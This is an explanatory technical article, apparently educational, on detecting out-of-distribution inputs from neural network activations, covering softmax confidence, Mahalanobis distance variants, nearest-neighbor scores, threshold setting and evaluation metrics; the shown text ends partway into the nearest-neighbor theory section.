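# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a network's activations: Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbor and energy scores

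## What does it mean for an input to look unfamiliar inside a network?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies, while a machine-learning model is running, inputs that do not resemble the data its developers used to build or test it. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network trained on examples of a fixed list of labels and then used where other things will also appear. The network always outputs one of these labels, so a classifier of cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog". A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can take over.

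In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace interest in anomalies back to 1969 and find that the fields in their title share most of their methods and differ mainly in how researchers run the tests. Comparing raw pixels works badly in all these fields because two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. One family of detectors therefore uses the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer.

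### From pixels to a confident answer

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color images that each show one of ten things, such as a bird, a frog or a truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the network receives it as 3,072 numbers. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list that a layer produces for an input is that input's activation, or feature vector, written $z$. Training determines what these numbers stand for. The last hidden layer is called the penultimate layer. In the ResNet-18 network that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) trained on CIFAR-10 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, this layer produces 512 numbers.

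Two short steps remain. The network computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers plus a constant: $\ell_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$ for class $c$. The softmax function then turns the ten logits into ten probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the answer, and people usually call that probability the network's confidence.

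Most of the problem comes from the softmax formula. It divides a total of 1 among the classes and leaves no share for "none of these". It also depends only on the differences between logits. A classifier with three classes and logits of 12, 5 and 4 has a confidence of 99.9%, and so does one with logits of 7, 0 and −1, although every logit is five points lower. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) report in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes.

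Training does little to prevent this. A network trained to tell trucks from cars needs only the features that separate the two, so it has no reason to represent the features that distinguish dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that if a dog shares some of the features the network associates with trucks, the network may label it a truck with high confidence.

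*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU network highly confident about it. The ReLU, the most common kind of hidden unit, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region its logits are linear functions of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There, each logit changes at a constant rate as the multiplier grows, so the logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by an ever larger margin and the confidence approaches 100%.

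Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but measurements on images show a less extreme version of the same effect. A CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained had a mean confidence of 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on images of house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images but stayed far above the 10% that an even split among ten classes would give.

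### Unfamiliar compared with what?

An input is unfamiliar only relative to reference data, a set of familiar inputs whose activations are compared with its own. The reference data can come from the training set or from the data developers used to test the model. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the reference data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the reference distribution has almost none. In experiments, researchers use whole datasets to represent the two distributions. They treat held-out test images from the classifier's own dataset as in-distribution and images from a dataset with other classes as OOD.

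That convention covers semantic shift, a shift to classes the model has no label for. Covariate shift changes an input's appearance but not its correct label, as fog, a new camera or a cartoon style would. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag it. Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurry dog is still a dog, so a good detector should let it pass. In other experiments, the detector is supposed to flag blurred or darkened images.

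With covariate shift, it is also unclear which inputs should count as unfamiliar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the images become out-of-distribution, so anyone who builds a test set from them has to choose a cutoff.

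Semantic shift also comes in degrees, from near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the reference data, to far-OOD inputs, which hardly do. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near, because it also shows single objects, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. They could find no clean division by content for ImageNet, which is much larger and has a thousand classes, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. For ImageNet, the "near" label therefore partly reflects how hard a dataset is to detect.

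### The baseline and the scores that set out to beat it

An OOD score is a single number computed from an input's activations or logits. Higher values mean less familiar inputs, though many papers reverse the sign. The simplest score uses softmax confidence, despite the problems described above. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed treating inputs with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) as suspect. The corresponding OOD score is 1 − MSP.

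Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that a classifier's confidence can be misleading as a probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But real digits mostly received even higher confidence, and the score was still useful for detection because detection only requires ranking the inputs.

Three later scores tried to improve on this by looking at what the softmax discards:

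- The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, is the distance from an input's activation to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely activations normally spread in each direction.
- The nearest-neighbor score of Sun and colleagues is the distance from an input's activation to the $k$-th closest activation in the reference data.
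- The energy score of Liu and colleagues combines all the logits into one number that keeps their overall level, which the softmax throws away.

All of these scores are post-hoc, meaning that anyone with access to a trained network's internals can compute them without retraining it. None of them has made the MSP baseline obsolete. Nine years after Hendrycks and Gimpel, Li and colleagues still describe it as highly competitive.

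### From a score to a flag

A detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. The usual way to choose the threshold requires no unfamiliar examples. It computes scores for familiar inputs that were held out of training and sets the threshold at a high quantile of those scores, such as the 95th percentile. About 5% of future familiar inputs will then score above the threshold. This share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags is called the false alarm rate.

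A small correction to the threshold turns the approximate false alarm rate into a guaranteed upper limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets the threshold at the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in ascending order, where $n$ is the number of held-out scores and $\alpha$ is the target false alarm rate. For 999 held-out inputs and a target of 1%, that is the 990th score. A new input from the familiar distribution then exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1%, however crude the score is. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a score that returned random numbers would satisfy it, though it would be useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

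The false alarm rate is also guaranteed only on average over possible held-out sets, and a developer has just one. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) makes this point and derives how much held-out data a developer needs for the guarantee to hold with high probability for their particular set. With 99 held-out inputs and a 1% target, the threshold is the largest score among them, and roughly one such set in twenty leads to a true false alarm rate above 3%. With 999 inputs, a rate that high almost never occurs.

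To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP reached an AUROC of 0.95 when they tested a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of scenery. The AUROC was only 0.61 when they took a program trained to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text and tested it on weblogs, which are close in style to newswire.

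A second common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. It can be poor even when the AUROC is good. Liu and colleagues tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 network against six OOD datasets. The average AUROC was 0.91, meaning that MSP ranked about nine in ten pairs of familiar and OOD images correctly, but the average FPR95 was 51%, meaning that about half of the OOD images still passed.

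Papers define the false positive rate (FPR) in two ways, and the resulting figures are not interchangeable. Liu, Sun, Lee and their colleagues call familiar inputs positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector misses. Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, so a false positive in their benchmark is a familiar input that the detector flags. Their "FPR@95" is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD ones. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

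### Why most flags can be wrong

Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar, and its detector catches 60% of the unfamiliar ones at a false alarm rate of 1%. It correctly flags 600 inputs, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 familiar ones, so under 6% of its 10,590 flags are correct.

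In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, the share of flags that are right, known as the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{catch rate}}{\pi \cdot \text{catch rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Recent work on other kinds of detector shows how misleading a test set can be on this point. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) evaluates detectors of failed runs by AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks. Precision was 0.97 or better, but 144 of the 165 runs were failures. For a detector that catches 63% of failures at a 10% false alarm rate, the expected precision falls to 0.25 if one run in twenty fails, and to 0.06 if one in a hundred does. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures the same effect by comparing one detector's precision in three pools. It was 1.000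 in the pool where all the items were positives, 0.910 where 82% were, and 0.183 where 10.5% were.

The detector in the worked example still has some use. An input that it flags is over fifty times as likely to be unfamiliar as an input picked at random, which is a decent reason to run a second, more demanding check but not to reject the input outright. For half of the flags to be right at the same catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.06%, but using a stricter threshold on the same score would also lower the catch rate.

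### Three questions that are easy to confuse

So far a flag has counted as right if the input was unfamiliar. But the people who install a detector usually want to know whether the input is from another distribution, whether the model will answer it wrongly, or whether the model will behave differently than it did in tests. The answers to these questions can differ for the same input.

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers as separate problems in 2016 and tested MSP on each. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and argue that a monitor should catch inputs outside that scope rather than unfamiliar inputs. A different network trained on the same images has a different scope, even though the line between familiar and unfamiliar images is the same.

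Their brightened images show that a network can classify unfamiliar inputs correctly. At the first brightening step, it labeled 80.4% of the images correctly, so a detector that flagged all of them would discard about four right answers for each wrong one it stopped. The network also mislabeled 6.3% of the untouched images, which are in-distribution by any definition, so a perfect OOD detector would let all of those errors through. An unfamiliar input is certain to be misclassified only under semantic shift, because its correct label is not one of the network's classes.

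*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three separate checks for an automated landing network that finds the runway in a camera image. They test whether the flight is within the operating conditions that the engineers specified, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the network can handle the image. An image can meet the specification and still look unlike anything in the training set. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the network's internal features, because an image can look valid and yield a confident output even when the features on which the prediction normally depends are absent.

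A classifier's behavior is little more than the label it returns, so a change in its behavior is nearly the same thing as a wrong answer. A language model, however, can change its behavior without stating anything false, for example by refusing requests it used to fulfill or using a software tool it never used in testing. It can also repeat in deployment the mistakes its testers recorded, which are errors but not changes in behavior. The test inputs are the natural reference data for detecting such changes, since the developer wants to know whether the test results still apply. An unfamiliar activation is only a reason to suspect that they do not, because a network can map very different activations to the same behavior. It can also behave differently on two nearly identical activations if they fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

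## How does the Mahalanobis score measure distance?

The Mahalanobis score uses the distance from an input's activations to the nearest class average, giving more weight to differences in directions where the activations of familiar inputs vary little.

### Distance in units of normal variation

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, and the activations for one class average (0, 0). Across familiar images of that class, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four. The Mahalanobis score squares the number of standard deviations, giving $2^2/4 = 1$ for the first point and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ for the second.

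Two variances are enough here only because the two numbers vary independently. In a real layer many of the numbers rise and fall together, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records this. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and its other entries show how each pair varies jointly. Lee and colleagues estimate it from the training images. They average the activations of each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$, subtract from every activation the mean of its own class, and average the products of these differences over all $N$ images:

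$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

All classes share this one matrix, so it describes the typical spread around a class mean and not the spread of any particular class. The score of a new activation $z$ is its smallest squared distance to a class mean:

$$D(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

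The formula is easier to read along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. These are perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$ in which familiar activations vary without any correlation, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$. In these directions the distance to a class mean is a plain sum:

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad a_i = u_i^\top (z-\mu_c)$$

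Suppose the two numbers in the example each have a variance of 2.125 and their covariance is 1.875. They usually rise and fall together, so the variance is 4 along the direction (1, 1) and only 0.25 along (1, −1). The point (1, 1) then scores 0.5. The point (1, −1) is just as far from the mean but scores 8, because its two numbers moved in opposite directions. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) describes an equivalent procedure called whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1 and then measures ordinary distance.

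After this rescaling, each direction contributes 1 on average to a familiar input's squared distance from its class mean, regardless of how much the activations vary along it. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) examines a ResNet layer with 512 activations, in which the nine directions with the most variance hold about 70% of the total. For familiar inputs, those nine directions therefore supply about 70% of the squared ordinary distance on average, but under 2% of the squared Mahalanobis distance. Nearly all of the remaining Mahalanobis distance comes from directions along which familiar activations vary very little.

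### Why the softmax suggests Gaussian classes

Lee and colleagues arrived at the score through Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points around a mean. If all the clouds share the covariance $\Sigma$ and class $c$ makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the inputs, then by Bayes' rule the probability of class $c$ given $z$ is proportional to

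$$\beta_c \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right)$$

Multiplying out the exponent gives three terms: $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ and $-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. The first is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The result is exactly a softmax classifier with weights $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and constants $b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c$.

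Without the canceled term, the softmax output does not indicate when an activation is far from every class. The Mahalanobis score keeps the term, so it can be used to detect such activations.

The derivation shows that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax, but a network that ends in a softmax can have activations with any distribution. Lee and colleagues say only that the activations might be Gaussian. As support, they labeled test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the accuracy of the network's own softmax on three datasets. This is good evidence that the means and the covariance preserve what separates the classes, but much weaker evidence about how activations are distributed far from the class means, where a detector has to work.

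### What tuning added to the first results

Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as OOD inputs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain score on the penultimate layer detected 54.51% of the house numbers. Two additions raised this to 96.42%.

Input pre-processing alters the image slightly before the final scoring. The detector works out which way each pixel would have to change to lower the score, moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction, and scores the new image:

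$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x D(x)\right)$$

This step is justified empirically, because it separated familiar and OOD images better in the paper's experiments. Layer ensembling computes a score at several depths of the network and takes a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression. In the table, ODIN is an older detector that also perturbs the input but uses softmax confidence.

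| Detector | House numbers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.47% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.51% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis, input pre-processing | 92.26% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis, layer ensembling | 91.45% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis, both | 96.42% | 0.991 |

Both additions need tuning, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on data from the test problem itself. They chose $\varepsilon$ from eleven values and fitted the layer weights on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 house numbers. A developer who does not know which OOD inputs will appear cannot do this. Lee and colleagues therefore also tuned the detector with adversarial images, which are familiar images with small changes that fool the network, in place of the house numbers. The share of house numbers caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 91.9% to 41.9% for a CIFAR-100 network.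 On the two other OOD datasets, the drop for the CIFAR-10 network was under two points, so the effect of not knowing the OOD data in advance varies a great deal.

The plain score needs none of this tuning, so its 54.51% is the fairer figure to compare with MSP's 32.47%. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since mostly gone back to scoring the penultimate layer alone.

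### The directions a classifier hardly uses

Kamoi and Kobayashi thought it implausible that all classes share the same covariance. A softmax classifier multiplies the activation by a weight vector for each class, so the activation's direction matters most. Each class's activations therefore tend to spread outward from the origin along a line, and classes that spread along different lines cannot have the same covariance. The score worked anyway, so they tested which directions in activation space made it work.

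They used the same task as Lee and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as OOD. The nine directions with the most variance gave an AUROC of 0.881 on their own, slightly worse than ordinary distance at 0.893. The other 503 directions gave 0.941, about the same as the full score's 0.939. But a simple classifier restricted to low-variance directions like these labeled only 20.5% of images correctly, against 10% for guessing. With the top nine directions it reached 94.1%, the same as with all 512.

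So on this task the score relied mostly on information that the classifier barely uses. A plausible reason is that familiar images share regularities that have little to do with their class and that other kinds of images lack. *MaRS* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a related detector on microscope images of tumors. Over 90% of the variance lay in fewer than a third of the directions, and OOD images stood out mainly in the low-variance directions.

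If the signal has little to do with classes, the detector may not need labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi dropped them and fitted a single Gaussian to all the training activations, with overall mean $\mu_0$ and overall covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$D_0(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

This label-free version, called the marginal Mahalanobis distance, also had an AUROC of 0.939. It suits reference data without classes, such as ordinary text. It also combined well with ODIN, as one would expect if the two detectors use different information. For a CIFAR-100 network and a set of small photographs not used for tuning, ODIN had an AUROC of 0.68, the label-free score 0.74 and the combination 0.86.

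### Subtracting what all the classes share

House numbers are far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 network, and the result is almost the opposite on near-OOD images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The label-free score had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance, compared with 0.75 for the usual score with class means. The scores of familiar and OOD images differed in the 120 directions with the most variance but were about the same in all the others, and including those others hid part of the difference.

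A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how irrelevant directions can obscure the difference between familiar and OOD points. They placed two familiar classes at −1 and 1 in the first of 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension, and put the OOD points around −3 and 3. An OOD point is then typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds about 64 to its score. The other 1,023 dimensions have the same distribution for familiar and OOD points, and they add about 1,023 to every score, with a standard deviation of about 45. Because of this variation, the AUROC was only 0.83, although the first dimension alone separates the two groups almost perfectly.

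Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the label-free distance from the distance to each class:

$$D_{\text{rel}}(z) = \min_c\left[(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right] - D_0(z)$$

In a direction where the classes do not differ, each class has nearly the same mean and variance as the whole dataset. That direction adds nearly the same amount to both distances, so subtracting one from the other removes this shared term and its random variation. In a direction that separates the classes, the overall variance is much larger than the variance within a class, so an OOD point's deviation adds far more to its distance from the class than to its distance from the whole dataset. In the simulation, the relative distance separated the two groups perfectly.

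On real data the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, just above MSP's 0.80. On a benchmark of DNA sequences from known and unknown bacteria, it raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.69. The plain score had reached 0.66 on that benchmark early in training, but got worse as the network became more accurate.

The gain can vanish after fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained network on a new task. For a vision transformer (a type of image network) trained on a large photo collection, the relative distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.67 to 0.80. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.94 with the plain score and 0.93 with the relative one. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not separate the classes, which leaves little to subtract.

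The two accounts of which directions carry the signal are compatible, because they concern different OOD data and networks. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) added and removed directions one after another in several image networks. Some networks needed only a few high-variance directions to detect OOD images well, others needed most of them, and one did best with mainly low-variance directions.

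Linderman, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, give the relative distance a meaning as a probability. They start from a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model of clusters that always leaves some probability for a cluster that nobody has seen yet. Given an activation, the model compares these possibilities:

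$$P(\text{known class } c \mid z) \propto N_c\, p(z \mid \text{class } c), \qquad P(\text{new class} \mid z) \propto \alpha\, p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the model's density at $z$ for a class with no examples, and $\alpha$ controls the prior probability of a new class. If the classes are Gaussians with a shared covariance, the log-odds that $z$ belongs to a known class are approximately $-\tfrac12 D_{\text{rel}}(z)$ plus a constant. The approximation requires many examples per class and class means that are far apart compared with the spread within a class. Even then, it can be off by up to the logarithm of the number of classes, mainly when several classes fit $z$ about equally well. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the model and the relative distance had the same AUROCs to four digits.

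This view also suggests a way to relax the assumption of a shared covariance. Linderman and colleagues found that the covariances of ImageNet's thousand classes differ by more than sampling error can explain. They then gave each class its own matrix and used a common prior to keep the matrices from differing too much. Near-OOD AUROC rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 0.898 to 0.906, but fell on ImageNet from 0.800 to 0.707. The drop was probably due to overfitting, because each class's matrix has 295,296 distinct entries for 768-dimensional activations. A simpler model with only variances for each class reached 0.810 on near-OOD images but did worse on far-OOD ones. The shared-covariance assumption is wrong for these networks, but it is hard to find an alternative that consistently works better.

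### Activations of unequal length

Müller and Hein trace much of the misfit to the length of the activations, $\lVert z\rVert$, also called the feature norm. Under a Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, the squared length should stay close to $\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$ plus the sum of the variances, because it is a sum of many terms whose random variations largely cancel. Müller and Hein found that the lengths in SwinV2-B, an ImageNet classifier with 1,024 numbers in its penultimate layer, varied far more than they would under a Gaussian, both between classes and within them.

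This damages the score because short activations tend to receive low scores whether or not the image is familiar. When Müller and Hein shortened the activations of OOD images, the detector missed more of the images, and when they lengthened the activations, it caught more. Short activations also explain some failures on very easy inputs. An image of a single color has little content to activate the network's features, so its activation is short and it can pass as familiar. On 17 synthetic tests of this kind, the score for SwinV2-B failed ten, where failing a test means that over 10% of its images passed as familiar.

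Mahalanobis++ divides every activation by its length, $z / \lVert z\rVert$, before computing the class means, the covariance and the score. With this scaling, SwinV2-B passed all 17 tests. Its FPR95 on NINCO, a set of photographs filtered to exclude ImageNet's classes, fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Using the relative distance without the scaling gave an average of 41.8%, so the scaling helped these networks much more than the subtraction did.

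The three of the 44 networks that scaling did not help support the explanation. Two of them were vision transformers from a training recipe called augreg, and Müller and Hein had found that the activation lengths of augreg networks were already close to what a Gaussian predicts. After scaling, their measure of how far class variances depart from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B but stayed at 0.05 for an augreg network.

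Scaling activations to unit length is not always the best choice. Janiak and colleagues divide the activation $z$ by $\lVert z\rVert^\beta$, so $\beta = 0$ leaves it unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives it unit length, as in Mahalanobis++. The best $\beta$ differed between networks and datasets, and they propose a way to choose it using only familiar data.

### Estimating the covariance from too few examples

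Every version of the score needs the inverse of a covariance matrix, which exists only if the reference activations vary in every direction. A set of $n$ activations can vary around its mean in at most $n-1$ independent directions. If $n$ is no larger than the number of dimensions $d$, some directions have an estimated variance of zero and the formula divides by zero.

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) studied the problem of estimating the covariance from too few examples, in chatbots that must learn to recognize each type of request from five examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model whose activations have 768 numbers, on such a small set. When they estimated the covariance from 60 examples, the AUROC for detecting unknown requests was 0.85. Estimating it from about 30,000 examples raised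 the AUROC to 0.99 without changing the model, so the activations already contained the information needed to detect these requests. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

The usual stopgap, a pseudoinverse, ignores the directions with zero estimated variance. With 60 examples that means at least 709 of the 768. Shrinkage instead mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

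$$\Sigma_{\text{shrink}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance. Each eigenvalue moves toward that average, so none is zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the variances of 4 and 0.25 in the first example become about 3.81 and 0.44, and the scores of 1 and 16 become about 1.05 and 9.1.

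In the hardest test by Talur and colleagues, with three types of request and 15 examples in all, shrinkage with $\alpha = 0.1$ raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.95. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which calculates a suitable $\alpha$ from the data, did equally well. With 1,500 examples, shrinkage made no difference.

Shrinkage also limits how much weight a low-variance direction can have. Yang, Kar and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) that, with that limit, the score has little signal for separating familiar inputs from OOD ones if training has left both with little variation in those directions.

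Bolluyt and Comaniciu go further and drop the directions with the least variance, keeping just enough directions to account for 95% or 99% of the total. They applied general-purpose image models to new classification tasks without retraining, and their version beat both the full Mahalanobis score and ordinary distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. This result and Kamoi and Kobayashi's seemingly opposite one can both be right, because a tiny variance can reflect either a real regularity in the familiar data or a feature that the new task never uses. The eigenvalue alone is not enough to tell which.

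An invertible covariance matrix may still be a poor estimate. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) drew 5,000 training points from a Gaussian in 2,000 dimensions and fitted a Gaussian to them. New points from the same distribution were much farther from the fitted Gaussian than the training points were, because the fit had adapted to random variation in the sample. A threshold based on training scores would therefore flag far too many familiar inputs, which is one reason to set the threshold on held-out inputs. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a similar risk in robotics. The Mahalanobis score detected every OOD run but tended to overfit the calibration data, which can lead it to flag successful runs that merely look different.

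Maciejewski and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 0.5 with 1,000 training points in each of two classes, again in 2,000 dimensions. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbors and doesn't estimate a covariance, stayed above 0.8 on the same task.

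## How does the nearest-neighbor score work?

The nearest-neighbor score is the distance from an input's activation to the $k$-th closest reference activation. It uses the stored activations directly, while the Mahalanobis score summarizes them with means and a covariance matrix. The nearest-neighbor score therefore needs no class labels and doesn't assume that familiar activations form a particular shape.

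### Storing the reference data and searching it

Sun and colleagues run every training image through the network, divide its penultimate-layer activation by its length, and store the result. The stored vectors $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_n$ are called a feature bank. For a new input, the detector scales the activation in the same way, measures its distance to every stored vector, sorts the distances and takes the $k$-th smallest:

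$$r_k(z) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

Here $\hat z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored vector. After scaling, all activations lie on a sphere of radius 1, so the score depends only on the angle between two activations and can't exceed 2. Setting the threshold requires held-out inputs, because a training image's own activation is already in the bank, at a distance of zero.

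The advantage over a single Gaussian is clearest when the familiar data form two clusters. Suppose an activation is a single number, left unscaled, and the reference points cluster tightly around −1 and +1 in equal numbers. Their mean is 0 and their variance is about 1. A new point at 0 is exactly at the mean, so its Mahalanobis score is 0, the lowest possible, while the familiar points score about 1. But the new point is about 1 unit from its nearest neighbor, much farther than any familiar point is from its own.

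If the clusters were two labeled classes, the Mahalanobis score would use a separate mean for each and would flag the point at 0. The problem arises when one class contains both clusters, as a "boat" class with kayaks and container ships might, or when the reference data have no labels.

### Why the distance measures density

The distance to the $k$-th neighbor shows how crowded the reference data are around a point. Suppose there are 1,000 reference points, and the tenth-nearest is 0.1 away from one input and 0.5 away from another. Both neighborhoods hold about 1% of the data, but in two dimensions the second has 25 times the area, so the data there are about 25 times sparser.

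Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, study the general form of this estimate:

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k-1}{N\,V_k(z)}$$

$N$ is the number of reference points and $V_k(z)$ is the volume of the ball around $z$ that just reaches the $k$-th neighbor. Using $k-1$ instead of $k$ corrects for the ball always ending at a data point. If the density is constant inside the ball, the estimate is right on average, whatever the distribution looks like elsewhere.

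That condition is hardest to meet where the data are sparse, which is where a detector is needed. The ball is large there and can reach into denser regions, so the average density inside it may be far from the density at its center. Zhao and Lai show that for distributions with tails, such as a Gaussian, the estimate falls off so slowly that its integral over the whole space is infinite instead of 1. The score is therefore more useful for ranking inputs than for assigning them probabilities.

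### What the theoretical guarantee assumes

Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r_k$ can give the same decisions as a Bayes classifier, which flags an input when its probability of being familiar is too low. If a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs is OOD, that probability is

$$P(\text{familiar} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

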